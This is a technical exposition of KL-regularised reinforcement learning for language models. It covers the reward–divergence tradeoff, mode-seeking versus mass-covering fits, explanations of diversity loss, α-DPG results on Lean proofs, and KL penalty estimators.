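### How much reward a given divergence buys

So far $\beta$ has determined which outputs the posterior favours. It also determines how much reward the posterior gains in total, and how far it moves from the reference model to get it. Write $t = 1/\beta$, and let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the reward under the reference model. The derivative of $\log Z = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[e^{t r(y)}]$ with respect to $t$ is the average reward under the posterior. For small $t$, that is for a strong penalty,

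$$\log Z \approx t m + \tfrac{1}{2} t^2 v, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(y)] \approx m + t v$$

The divergence from the reference model follows from the definition of the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) = t\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(y)] - \log Z \approx \tfrac{1}{2} t^2 v$$

The gain in reward is proportional to $t$ and the divergence to $t^2$. Eliminating $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(y)] - m \approx \sqrt{2 v\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

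Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. For the greetings, the variance of the reward is 0.45. At $\beta = 4$ the divergence is 0.016 nats, and the formula gives a gain of 0.118, while the true gain is 0.122. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives 0.52, and the true gain is 0.56. The formula is exact at every $\beta$ if the reward has a normal distribution under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues chose a divergence of 10 nats for positive sentiment. With a normally distributed reward, the best policy at that divergence would have an average reward about 4.5 standard deviations above the reference model's.

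No other policy can gain more for the same divergence, because it would then have a higher penalised reward than the posterior. For rewards between 0 and 1, a similar argument gives a limit that holds for any policy, however it was trained. The identity implies that $J(\pi)$ never exceeds $\beta \log Z$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \le \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \beta \log Z$$

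for every $\beta$. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, bounds $\log Z$ by $m/\beta + 1/(8\beta^2)$, and choosing the $\beta$ that makes the right-hand side smallest leaves a gain of at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)/2}$. A model that is 0.02 nats from its reference model can't have raised its pass rate by more than 10 percentage points.

At the posterior for a given $\beta$, a small increase in divergence raises the average reward at a rate of exactly $\beta$ per nat. This is because, as $t = 1/\beta$ increases, the average reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the posterior, and the divergence grows at $t$ times that rate. The reward gained per nat is therefore very large near the reference model, and it falls to 0.1 at the posterior for $\beta = 0.1$.

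Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the average reward was approximately linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues list this among the regularities that their Bayesian account did not yet explain. The expansion above gives the same relationship, but it compares the exact posteriors for different values of $\beta$. Bai and colleagues followed policies during training, and those policies are not guaranteed to match any of the posteriors.

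When a policy moves smoothly away from the reference model, a small step generally changes the reward in proportion to the step's size. It changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at the reference model. As long as the reward increases, it therefore grows at first as the square root of the KL divergence, even under a badly designed algorithm, so this pattern doesn't need a Bayesian explanation. The posterior is distinctive in having the steepest possible initial slope against that square root, $\sqrt{2v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. To test whether training follows the posterior, one would measure $v$ and compare the observed slope with $\sqrt{2v}$. If the total variance is 1 but three-quarters of it comes from some prompts getting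 better answers than others, the steepest possible slope is 0.71, not 1.41.

The expansion only covers small divergences, so a relation that stays linear over a whole training run is more informative. If rewards were normally distributed, the relation would also be linear at larger divergences for the exact posteriors. For a real run to show this, it would have to stay close to those posteriors or fall short of them by a constant factor.

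### Whether the posterior is the right goal

Korbak and colleagues treat the diversity of the posterior as an advantage. A simple objection is that the best action is rarely random. If someone asks a model one question and will read one answer, the model should give the answer that looks best given the available information, because any probability on other answers lowers the expected quality. On this view, a policy with zero entropy is often the right goal, and the collapse at $\beta = 0$ is a problem only when the reward is wrong or when early collapse stops training from finding better answers.

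Korbak and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote about translation and summarisation, where people may want only the single best output. They give two reasons for still caring about the distribution. First, a model that spreads its probability can express uncertainty, and large pretrained models are often well calibrated, which makes them safer to use where mistakes have serious consequences. Second, the single most likely output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution, such as sampling several solutions to a problem and taking the most common answer, do better. These are good reasons not to discard a pretrained model's probabilities, but weaker reasons to want the posterior in particular, because the reward is meant to change those probabilities and may not leave them calibrated.

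Diversity is useful when a model gets several attempts, but the KL penalty isn't the obvious way to get it. Suppose method A solves a problem with probability 0.6, method B solves it whenever A doesn't, and the model has two attempts. Always using A solves the problem 60% of the time. If the attempts must be independent, the best policy is to choose A with probability 0.6 each time, which succeeds 76% of the time. If the model knows that its first attempt failed, it can always succeed by trying A and then B, without any randomness. The second attempt only needs to be rewarded for solving the problem when the first has failed. Similarly, someone who wants ten different answers can reward a set of answers for its variety. Staying close to the distribution of internet text may provide some variety, but there is no reason to expect it to be the right amount or kind.

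The case for the posterior is stronger if the model is meant to predict text rather than choose actions, because its users then want the probabilities themselves. A user who wants to know how a conversation might go needs the range of plausible continuations in roughly the right proportions, and the posterior changes those proportions only as far as the reward requires. Hubinger and colleagues have the same aim when they treat RLHF as conditioning a predictor. Even for a model that acts, staying close to existing text has some value if people can't judge the outputs reliably, because it limits how far training can exploit their mistakes.

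Others see the KL penalty mainly as a training aid that keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for developers to update the reward model as the outputs shift. If so, the penalty's exact form matters little. Many methods that increase the reward while limiting the change in the policy should work about equally well, at least while training changes the model only slightly.

With a perfect reward and unlimited compute, someone who sees the penalty as an aid would remove it, while Korbak and colleagues would keep it. They point out that RL without a KL term leads to degenerate text, whereas non-RL methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work about as well as KL-regularised RL. They infer that KL-regularised RL succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises a reward.

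The comparison suggests that a well-chosen target is enough for good results, but it doesn't show that the target has to be this posterior. MARA, for example, uses a different one. The comparison also doesn't rule out the other explanation, since a method that matches a target near the reference model also limits how far the policy can move. For a model that gives one answer at a time to questions with reliable checkers, the objection to deliberate randomness seems right, and the KL penalty is best seen as a safeguard. For open-ended writing, or for a model whose probabilities people intend to use, a distribution is the natural goal, and the posterior is a reasonable default as long as the reference model's proportions are worth keeping.

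## Fitting the posterior with a limited model

The posterior is the best policy only if the policy can be any distribution, and a language model can represent only some distributions. The identity implies that the best of these is the one with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. If none of them equals the posterior, the model is misspecified, and the best fit can be very different from the posterior. Several papers attribute the diversity that models lose in RL to the direction of the divergence.

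### Two ways to miss the target

Suppose a model writes two-word greetings. The first word is "Guten" or "Buenos", the second is "Tag" or "días", and the reference model writes all four combinations equally often. The two real greetings get a reward of 1 and the two mixtures get 0. At $\beta = 0.257$, the posterior gives each real greeting 49% and each mixture 1%. But the policy is limited in that its choice of second word cannot depend on its first.

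| Distribution | "Guten Tag" | "Buenos días" | Mixtures | Reverse KL to the posterior | Forward KL to the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy by reverse KL | 95.3% | 0.06% | 4.7% | 0.67 | 2.96 |
| Best policy by forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Minimising the reverse KL gives a policy that uses one language and almost never the other. A policy that prefers Spanish would do equally well. The policy that minimises the forward KL uses both languages, but half of its greetings are nonsense.

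The reverse KL is an average over the policy's outputs. An output that the policy never produces adds nothing to it, however likely that output is under the posterior, but an output that the policy does produce adds a lot if it is very unlikely under the posterior. The forward KL is an average over the posterior's outputs, so it heavily penalises a policy that gives too little probability to outputs that are likely under the posterior, and only lightly penalises one that puts some probability on unlikely outputs. The reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking (or zero-forcing), where a mode is a region of high probability, and the forward KL is usually called mass-covering.

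If a policy misses some of the posterior's modes but copies its proportions on a set of outputs with total posterior probability $m$, and never writes anything else, its reverse KL to the posterior is $-\log m$. This divergence is 0.69 nats when the policy misses half of the posterior and 2.3 nats when it misses nine-tenths. With a 0/1 reward and $\beta = 0.001$, losing one percentage point of pass rate raises the reverse KL by $0.01/0.001 = 10$ nats if the divergence from the reference model stays the same. Missing half of the posterior lowers the KL-regularised reward by $\beta \ln 2$, which is equivalent to losing 7 percentage points of pass rate at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.07 points at $\beta = 0.001$.

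The greetings show how this plays out as $\beta$ falls. If the policy picks the German word with probability $p$ in each position, the best $p$ satisfies

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2p - 1}{\beta}$$

For $\beta \ge 0.5$ the only solution is $p = 0.5$, so the best policy is the reference model. For $\beta < 0.5$ two better solutions appear, one favouring each language. At $\beta = 0.4$ the policy that favours German writes "Guten Tag" 73% of the time and "Buenos días" 2% of the time, although the posterior gives them 46% each. The posterior gives the two languages equal probability at every $\beta$, so the imbalance comes from the model's limitation.

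### When the bias disappears

If the policy's choice of second word can depend on the first, the policy can represent the posterior exactly. Both divergences are zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else, so they now have the same optimum. "Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how a model approximates the posterior when it isn't flexible enough to match it exactly.

A model can approximate the posterior well without being perfectly flexible. If some setting of the weights comes within 0.02 nats of the posterior in reverse KL, the best setting is at least as close. By Pinsker's inequality, the best setting then gives every set of outputs a probability within 0.1 of its posterior value. Large language models learn distributions with an enormous number of peaks in pretraining, so the common textbook illustration of mode-seeking, which fits a single bell curve to a distribution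 with two peaks, may not carry over to them.

The objective barely penalises even a flexible model for losing rare modes, since dropping answers that make up 1% of the posterior raises the reverse KL divergence by only 0.01 nats. Someone who samples hundreds of answers to a hard question may need those rare answers.

The other reason is that some posteriors are hard for any language model that writes one token at a time. To reproduce the posterior's next-token probabilities, a model has to compute how likely each possible opening is to end in success. For example, a checker might accept a text if it ends with a prime factor of a given large number. Checking the factor is easy, but the filtered model must get its first digit right before writing the rest, which amounts to factoring the number. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that for some simple checkers no autoregressive model can match the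 filtered model. He adds that researchers suspect this is true even of a checker that looks for one particular word. The proofs rule out an exact match, but they don't establish how close an approximation can get.

### Why a small penalty favours narrow policies

With a 0/1 reward, the posterior approaches the filtered model as $\beta$ falls to 0. Training can't target the filtered model directly by minimising the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}})$, because it is infinite for any policy that can produce a failing output. This includes practically every language model, so the objective can't rank one above another.

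The alternative is to keep the posterior as the target and lower $\beta$. Dymetman argues that this sends a limited model somewhere else. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with pass rates $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\pi'}$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi^*) = \big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_0)\big] - \frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_{\pi'}}{\beta}$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $\beta$, and the last term grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. Any advantage in pass rate, however small, therefore outweighs the bracket once $\beta$ is small enough.

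He illustrates this with the five outputs, which have probabilities 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0 under the filtered model. One policy passes 93% of the time and nearly matches these proportions. Its total variation distance from the filtered model, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of outputs, is 0.07. Another policy passes 98% of the time but gives the third output a probability of 88%, and its distance is 0.54. From his numbers, the first policy scores better on the objective when $\beta$ is above about 0.064, and the second scores better when it is below.

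The filtered model would beat both at a small enough $\beta$, but a limited model can't reach it. Dymetman argues that a limited model can easily memorise. To write one correct text every time, it only has to prefer one token at each position, which even a very crude model can do. Writing all the correct texts in the right proportions is harder, because the model has to coordinate its choices at every point where the texts branch. So he expects a small $\beta$ to push limited models towards a few memorised outputs. He describes this as a qualitative prediction, not a proven result.

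Among policies that always pass, however, the objective is still highest for the one closest to the reference model, and a policy that covers more of the correct answers can be closer. As $\beta$ falls, the best policy in a limited family is the one with the highest attainable pass rate and, among those that tie, the smallest divergence from the reference model. This policy produces a single text only if no broader policy in the family passes as often.

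### Twenty-seven sequences

Dymetman tests his argument on a model small enough for exact computation. Its outputs are the 27 three-token sequences over 0, 1 and 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens are equal, as they are in nine of the 27. The reference model has random weights, conditions each token on all the earlier ones, and produces a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The third token can't depend directly on the first, so the policy can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman maximises the penalised objective by gradient ascent, without sampling noise, for a range of $\beta$.

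| $\beta$ | Entropy of the trained policy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability, falls from about 3.1 nats near the reference model to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. Its total variation distance from the filtered model first shrinks, as the policy stops writing sequences that fail, and then grows to about 0.67 as it concentrates on a few that pass. A direct search found a bigram model much closer to the filtered model, at a distance of about 0.37. Eight different random reference models gave the same pattern, with an average distance of 0.70 at $\beta = 0.02$, where 0.36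 was attainable.

Dymetman concludes that the objective leads the policy to approximate the filtered model far less well than the family allows. This is right about closeness to the filtered model, but the bigram model with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model produces sequences that pass only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model's. A user who needs sequences that pass might well prefer the collapsed policy.

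The family's limits also explain only part of the collapse. A bigram model can copy each token from the one before, so that it writes only 000, 111 and 222 and always passes, and it can give these three sequences any probabilities. The filtered model gives them about 51% in total, and gives 000 alone about a third. By the formula for missing modes, the best policy on these three sequences is 0.67 nats from the filtered model, while always writing 000 is about 1.1 nats away. The three-sequence policy's penalised reward is therefore higher by about $0.4\beta$ at every small $\beta$, and its entropy is about 0.9. Misspecification can account for the drop from nine sequences to three, but the drop from three to one happens because the optimiser fails to find the best policy in the family.

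Another of Dymetman's runs supports this. He removed the handicap, so that the policy could represent every distribution over the 27 sequences, including the exact posterior. Gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at small $\beta$. The collapse was much weaker when he started from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$. The target and the family were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the path training took.

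### Training towards an explicit target

If the filtered model is the real goal, other divergences can aim at it directly. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filt}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, is finite for any policy that gives every correct answer a reasonable probability. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman used it in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021), with an algorithm called distributional policy gradient (DPG). For a target $p$, the gradient is

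$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

This has the form of an RL update in which the reward for an output is $p(y)/\pi_\theta(y) - 1$. The reward is positive if the output is less likely under the policy than under the target, and negative if it is more likely. The $-1$ doesn't change the average update and only reduces noise. Unlike KL-regularised RL, the method needs the target's normalising constant, because without it the ratio would have the wrong scale. For the filtered model, that constant is the reference model's pass rate on the question.

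Go, Korbak and colleagues generalised the method to f-divergences in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023). An f-divergence is the average of $f(\pi_\theta(y)/p(y))$ over samples $y$ from the target $p$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Both directions of the KL are f-divergences. Their algorithm, f-DPG, is again an RL update, with the reward $-f'(\pi_\theta(y)/p(y))$.

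Kruszewski and colleagues applied f-DPG to the filtered model with a one-parameter set of f-divergences that runs from the forward KL at $\alpha = 0$ to the reverse KL at $\alpha = 1$. In their version, α-DPG, the reward is

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{filt}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right\}$$

The cap of 10 is there because the ratio can become huge when $\alpha$ is small. The table gives the reward for four kinds of answer.

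| Answer | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, written ten times too often | −0.9 | −0.68 | −0.002 |
| Correct, written as often as it should be | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, written a hundred times too rarely | 10 (capped) | 9 | 0.005 |

At $\alpha = 0$, the training signal discourages an overused correct answer almost as strongly as a wrong one. At $\alpha = 0.999$, all correct answers get nearly the same reward, so the method is close to ordinary RL on the pass rate with no penalty.

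The same shift is visible in a formula that Kruszewski and colleagues prove. If $\mu$ is the policy's pass rate and $\pi_{\text{pass}}$ is the policy conditioned on passing, then

$$D_\alpha(\pi, \pi_{\text{filt}}) = \frac{1 - \mu^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + \mu^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi_{\text{pass}}, \pi_{\text{filt}})$$

The first term penalises the policy for wrong answers, and the second for having the wrong proportions among its correct ones. Their example has three answers, and the first and third are correct and equally likely under the filtered model. At $\alpha = 0$, a policy that writes all three about equally often has a divergence of 0.42, and one that writes them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.57. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the order reverses, with 0.75 for the first policy and 0.58 for the second.

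As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the penalty for wrong answers approaches $(1-\mu)/(1-\alpha)$. The corresponding penalty in KL-regularised RL is $(1-\mu)/\beta$, so $1-\alpha$ plays much the same role as $\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ changes the divergence, but it also increases the penalty for wrong answers, as lowering $\beta$ does. This makes it harder to attribute the results to the direction of the divergence alone.

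Filtered fine-tuning (also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning) is a common and much simpler method that also minimises a forward KL. Developers sample answers from the reference model, keep the ones that pass and train the policy to imitate them. The kept answers are samples from the filtered model, so this minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filt}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ for each question. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that, unlike DPG, filtered fine-tuning wastes many samples when the reference model rarely passes, and can overfit because it reuses a fixed set of answers. If developers keep every passing answer, questions are also weighted in proportion to their pass rates, so the hardest ones have the least influence.

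### Proofs in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a programming language that checks formal proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 10,000 solvable problems, setting aside 200 for testing. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. They trained for 200 steps, with four attempts at each of 128 problems per step, or about ten attempts per problem in total. They then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem.

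Pass@1 is the average share of proofs that are valid. For pass@256, half a percentage point is one of the 200 problems. The last column measures the variety of lemmas the proofs use.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Problems gained or lost | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3 | 86.5 | – | 4.14 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0$ | 61.8 | 88.0 | +3 | 3.90 |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 | +4 | 3.87 |
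| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 62.8 | 86.5 | 0 | 3.86 |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 64.8 | 86.5 | 0 | 3.68 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0 | 86.0 | −1 | 3.47 |
| $\alpha = 0.95$ | 68.6 | 84.5 | −4 | 3.19 |
| $\alpha = 0.96$ | 69.6 | 86.0 | −1 | 3.16 |
| $\alpha = 0.97$ | 70.3 | 81.5 | −10 | 2.85 |
| $\alpha = 0.98$ | 69.8 | 83.5 | −6 | 2.88 |
| $\alpha = 0.99$ | 70.6 | 82.5 | −8 | 2.74 |
| $\alpha = 0.995$ | 72.0 | 82.5 | −8 | 2.59 |
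| $\alpha = 0.997$ | 72.2 | 83.5 | −6 | 2.69 |
| $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7 | 81.5 | −10 | 2.54 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 70.0 | 81.0 | −11 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 | +1 | 3.94 |

As $\alpha$ increases, the model produces more valid proofs per attempt, but its proofs are less varied and, on the whole, it solves fewer problems. GRPO without a penalty gains nearly 15 points of pass@1, but the reference model overtakes it once each has 16 attempts. On one test problem, all 16 proofs that Kruszewski and colleagues sampled from the GRPO model were identical. GRPO and α-DPG with $\alpha = 0.999$ both made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but they also made some hard problems unsolvable within 256 attempts.

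The trend is convincing, but the gains in coverage at low $\alpha$ are small. The best setting solves four more problems than the reference model, while the neighbouring settings 0.96 and 0.97 differ by nine. Pass@k training, which rewards a group of attempts for containing at least one success, reached 87.5% on pass@256, two problems fewer than the best α-DPG model, but it hardly improved pass@1.

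The last row of the table matters most for the role of the divergence. GRPO with $\beta = 0.1$, which in principle minimises a reverse KL to the posterior, comes within 1.1 points of pass@1 and two problems of α-DPG with $\alpha = 0$, which minimises a forward KL. The reverse KL can evidently preserve coverage when the penalty is strong and training is short. GRPO with $\beta = 0$, which collapsed, does not target a posterior.

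None of these models is close to its target. At $\beta = 0.1$ a valid proof gains a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in its odds, so on a problem that the reference model solves once in 256 attempts, the exact posterior would succeed 99% of the time. The trained model's average was 61%. Some of this gap comes from generalisation, since no reward was computed for the test problems, and some must come from the short training. The experiment therefore compares methods after a fixed amount of training and can't show what fully minimising each divergence would produce.

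Kruszewski and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one model. They add that α-DPG is unstable for $\alpha$ of about 0.5 or less unless the reward is capped, and that the cap stops training from following the exact gradient of the stated divergence. Khalifa and colleagues had dealt with the instability by sampling from a second copy of the policy, which they updated only when the estimated distance to the target had fallen.

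### Three explanations for the loss of diversity

The first possible explanation is that the target is narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the posterior itself is concentrated at the settings people use. This is probably a sufficient explanation for learned rewards with a small $\beta$. It fails for 0/1 rewards, because the exact posterior never makes a correct answer rarer than it is under the prior, so the losses in Lean must have another cause.

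Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence used to approximate the target "with gradient descent within a restricted parametric family". In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the reverse KL. They argue that standard RL aims at a single best output, and that adding a KL penalty doesn't change that aim. But by the identity, the penalty makes the posterior the target, and the posterior gives probability to many correct answers if the reference model does.

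Their remedy, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO that compares two distributions over each group of sampled answers. One is proportional to the exponentiated reward, and the other comes from the policy's average log-probability per token. The term penalises the squared difference between them, as a more stable substitute for the forward KL. On a set of hard combinatorial problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality and GRPO scored 40.1%. When the problems were presented as images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. These gains are useful, but they can't be attributed to the change of divergence alone, because the new target also leaves out the reference model. Two sampled answers with the same reward should therefore get the same weight, however different their probabilities were before training. A group also contains only answers that the policy already writes, so the term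 can't restore a solution that no longer appears in the samples.

The third explanation is that gradient ascent itself favours whatever is already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a policy that has one adjustable score per outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates and normalises them. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward. Following the gradient of the average reward changes the score of outcome $i$ at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, so

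$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) - p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

The factor $p_i$ arises because the policy learns about an outcome only by sampling it. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the probability of the more common one grows faster.

The effect can be large for the model that solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare one 1% of the time. If all wrong answers are treated as a single outcome, solving the equation gives a ratio of 73 to 1 between the methods when the pass rate reaches 90%, and 238 to 1 when it reaches 99%. At the 99% pass rate, the rare method's probability is 0.4%, down from 1% before training, whereas an exact posterior with the same pass rate would give it 9.9%. This mechanism can therefore lower pass@k even when rewards are equal, the policy is perfectly flexible and there is no sampling noise.

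The paper also presents collapse as inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm, and says the equation holds even with KL regularisation. Its proof covers only the plain gradient of the average reward, and both of these broader claims are false. Natural-gradient ascent, a standard alternative that measures step size by the change in the distribution, makes the log ratio grow at the rate $r_i - r_j$, so equally rewarded outcomes keep their ratio. Adding a KL penalty replaces $r_i$ with the modified reward, which rises as an outcome's probability falls below its posterior value. The posterior is then the only resting point where all probabilities are positive, and gradient ascent with small enough steps eventually reaches it.

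Recovery can take a very long time, though, because the rate at which a rare outcome recovers is also proportional to its probability. Suppose $\beta = 0.01$ and an outcome that should be as likely as the dominant one has fallen to 0.0001. In 8,000 steps of the size that Dymetman used, its probability would grow by only about 1.5%, to 0.0001015. This probably explains why his unrestricted policy stayed collapsed even though it could represent the posterior. Early in training, when most outputs still fail, the reward dominates and the common answers gain probability faster than the others, which are too rare to recover by the time the penalty matters.

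*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* supports its account with a small grid in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both goals early on but ended up reaching the first almost exclusively, whereas choosing every path equally often would give a ratio of only 5 to 1.

The paper's fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group of samples. The paper tests this fix with a 4-billion-parameter model on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known, finite list of valid answers, and measures the share of those answers the model finds.

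| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a causal graph | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing a 3D structure | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding a Boolean expression | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The improvement is large, but the scaling changes the goal as well as the dynamics. Without a penalty, the scaled update converges to probabilities proportional to rewards, which makes all valid answers equally likely. A method with that goal should find more of the valid answers than sampling in the reference model's proportions would, whatever caused the collapse. The comparison also omits the untrained model, so we can't tell how many valid answers GRPO lost.

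Better evidence comes from runs by GX-Chen and colleagues in which a model that had to pick 1 or 2 settled on 2, although the reference model favoured 1. A 3-billion-parameter model can easily represent a random choice between two numbers, and other training methods produced such a choice. Neither a narrow target nor a limited family can explain those runs. Since the equation above favours the more common choice, sampling noise must have made 2 more common before the feedback reinforced it.

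### Observations that would separate the causes

| Observation | Narrow target | Limited family | Training dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds between equally rewarded outputs change | No | Possible | Yes |
| The same network can hold a more diverse policy with a higher penalised reward | No | No | Yes |
| The result depends on the starting point or the schedule | No | Only between near-ties | Yes |
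| A larger network loses less diversity | No | Yes | Not necessarily |

The first test takes little compute and can be run by anyone with access to both models. It compares the log-odds between pairs of correct answers before and after training. If the trained model is the posterior, the log-odds of every pair shift exactly as the log-ratio rule predicts. Any further shift has to come from the variational family or the training.

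To test whether the objective favours the collapsed model or RL missed a better policy, one could fine-tune the same network on filtered outputs of the reference model, or start it from a policy trained at a larger $\beta$, and compare its penalised reward with that of the collapsed model. If the more diverse model scores higher, RL missed a better policy that the network could represent. If the collapsed model still scores higher after a thorough search for alternatives, the objective favours it within that family. The comparison is practical only for fairly large $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a KL difference of 0.4 nats changes the penalised reward by 0.04, which a few thousand samples can detect. At $\beta = 0.001$ the change is 0.0004, and measuring pass rates that precisely takes millions of samples.

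Kruszewski and colleagues propose, as future work, starting training at a low $\alpha$ to encourage coverage and raising it gradually. If the final model is more diverse than one trained at the high $\alpha$ throughout, the training path affects the result. If the two models are similar, the optimum within the model family probably determines the result. For small models, the evidence so far mostly suggests that the path matters. The question is open for large language models, and the Lean results don't fully support Kruszewski and colleagues' conclusion that the divergence is the true source of the loss of diversity.

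## Computing, weakening and dropping the penalty in training

The gradient of the penalised objective is $-\beta$ times the gradient of the policy's reverse KL to the posterior, so following it moves the policy towards the posterior. Many training runs don't follow this gradient. Training code estimates the penalty from samples because summing over all outputs is infeasible, and some popular estimators give the gradient of a different objective. Some developers drop the penalty when the reward comes from a checker, and others repeatedly replace the reference model during training.

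### Two estimates of the penalty

For a sampled output $y$, let $u = \pi_0(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. The two most common estimates of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$ are

$$\mathrm{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = u - 1 - \log u$$

The names come from a blog post by John Schulman. K1 is the log ratio whose average defines the divergence. K3 adds $u - 1$ to K1, and this term averages to zero over the policy's outputs because $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_0(y)/\pi_\theta(y) = 1$. Both estimates are therefore unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative.

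The model that answers "yes" or "no" has a reference probability of 0.5 for each answer. If the policy says "yes" 90% of the time, K1 is 0.59 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no", while K3 is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no". Both average 0.37, the true divergence, and their standard deviations are almost the same. If the policy says "yes" only 60% of the time, K1 has a standard deviation of 0.20 and K3 one of about 0.005. Developers like K3 for this lower variance, but the advantage depends on the policy being close to the reference model.

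### In the reward or in the loss

Early RLHF code subtracted $\beta$ times the KL estimate from the reward. It treated the estimate as a fixed number for each sampled output, and RL made the output more or less likely based on the adjusted reward. GRPO popularised adding the estimate to the loss instead, so automatic differentiation computes how the estimate for each sampled output changes with the weights.

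The true gradient contains both effects. For any estimate $k$ that depends on the weights, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

An estimate in the loss contributes only the term with $\nabla_\theta k$, and an estimate in the reward contributes only the term with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The loss version leaves out how changing the weights changes which outputs the policy produces, so an estimate can have the right average value but the wrong average gradient.

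For K1, $\nabla_\theta k$ is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. K1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. By the same argument, K1 in the reward gives the complete gradient, provided the samples come from the current policy.

For K3 in the loss, the calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \mathrm{K3}] = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

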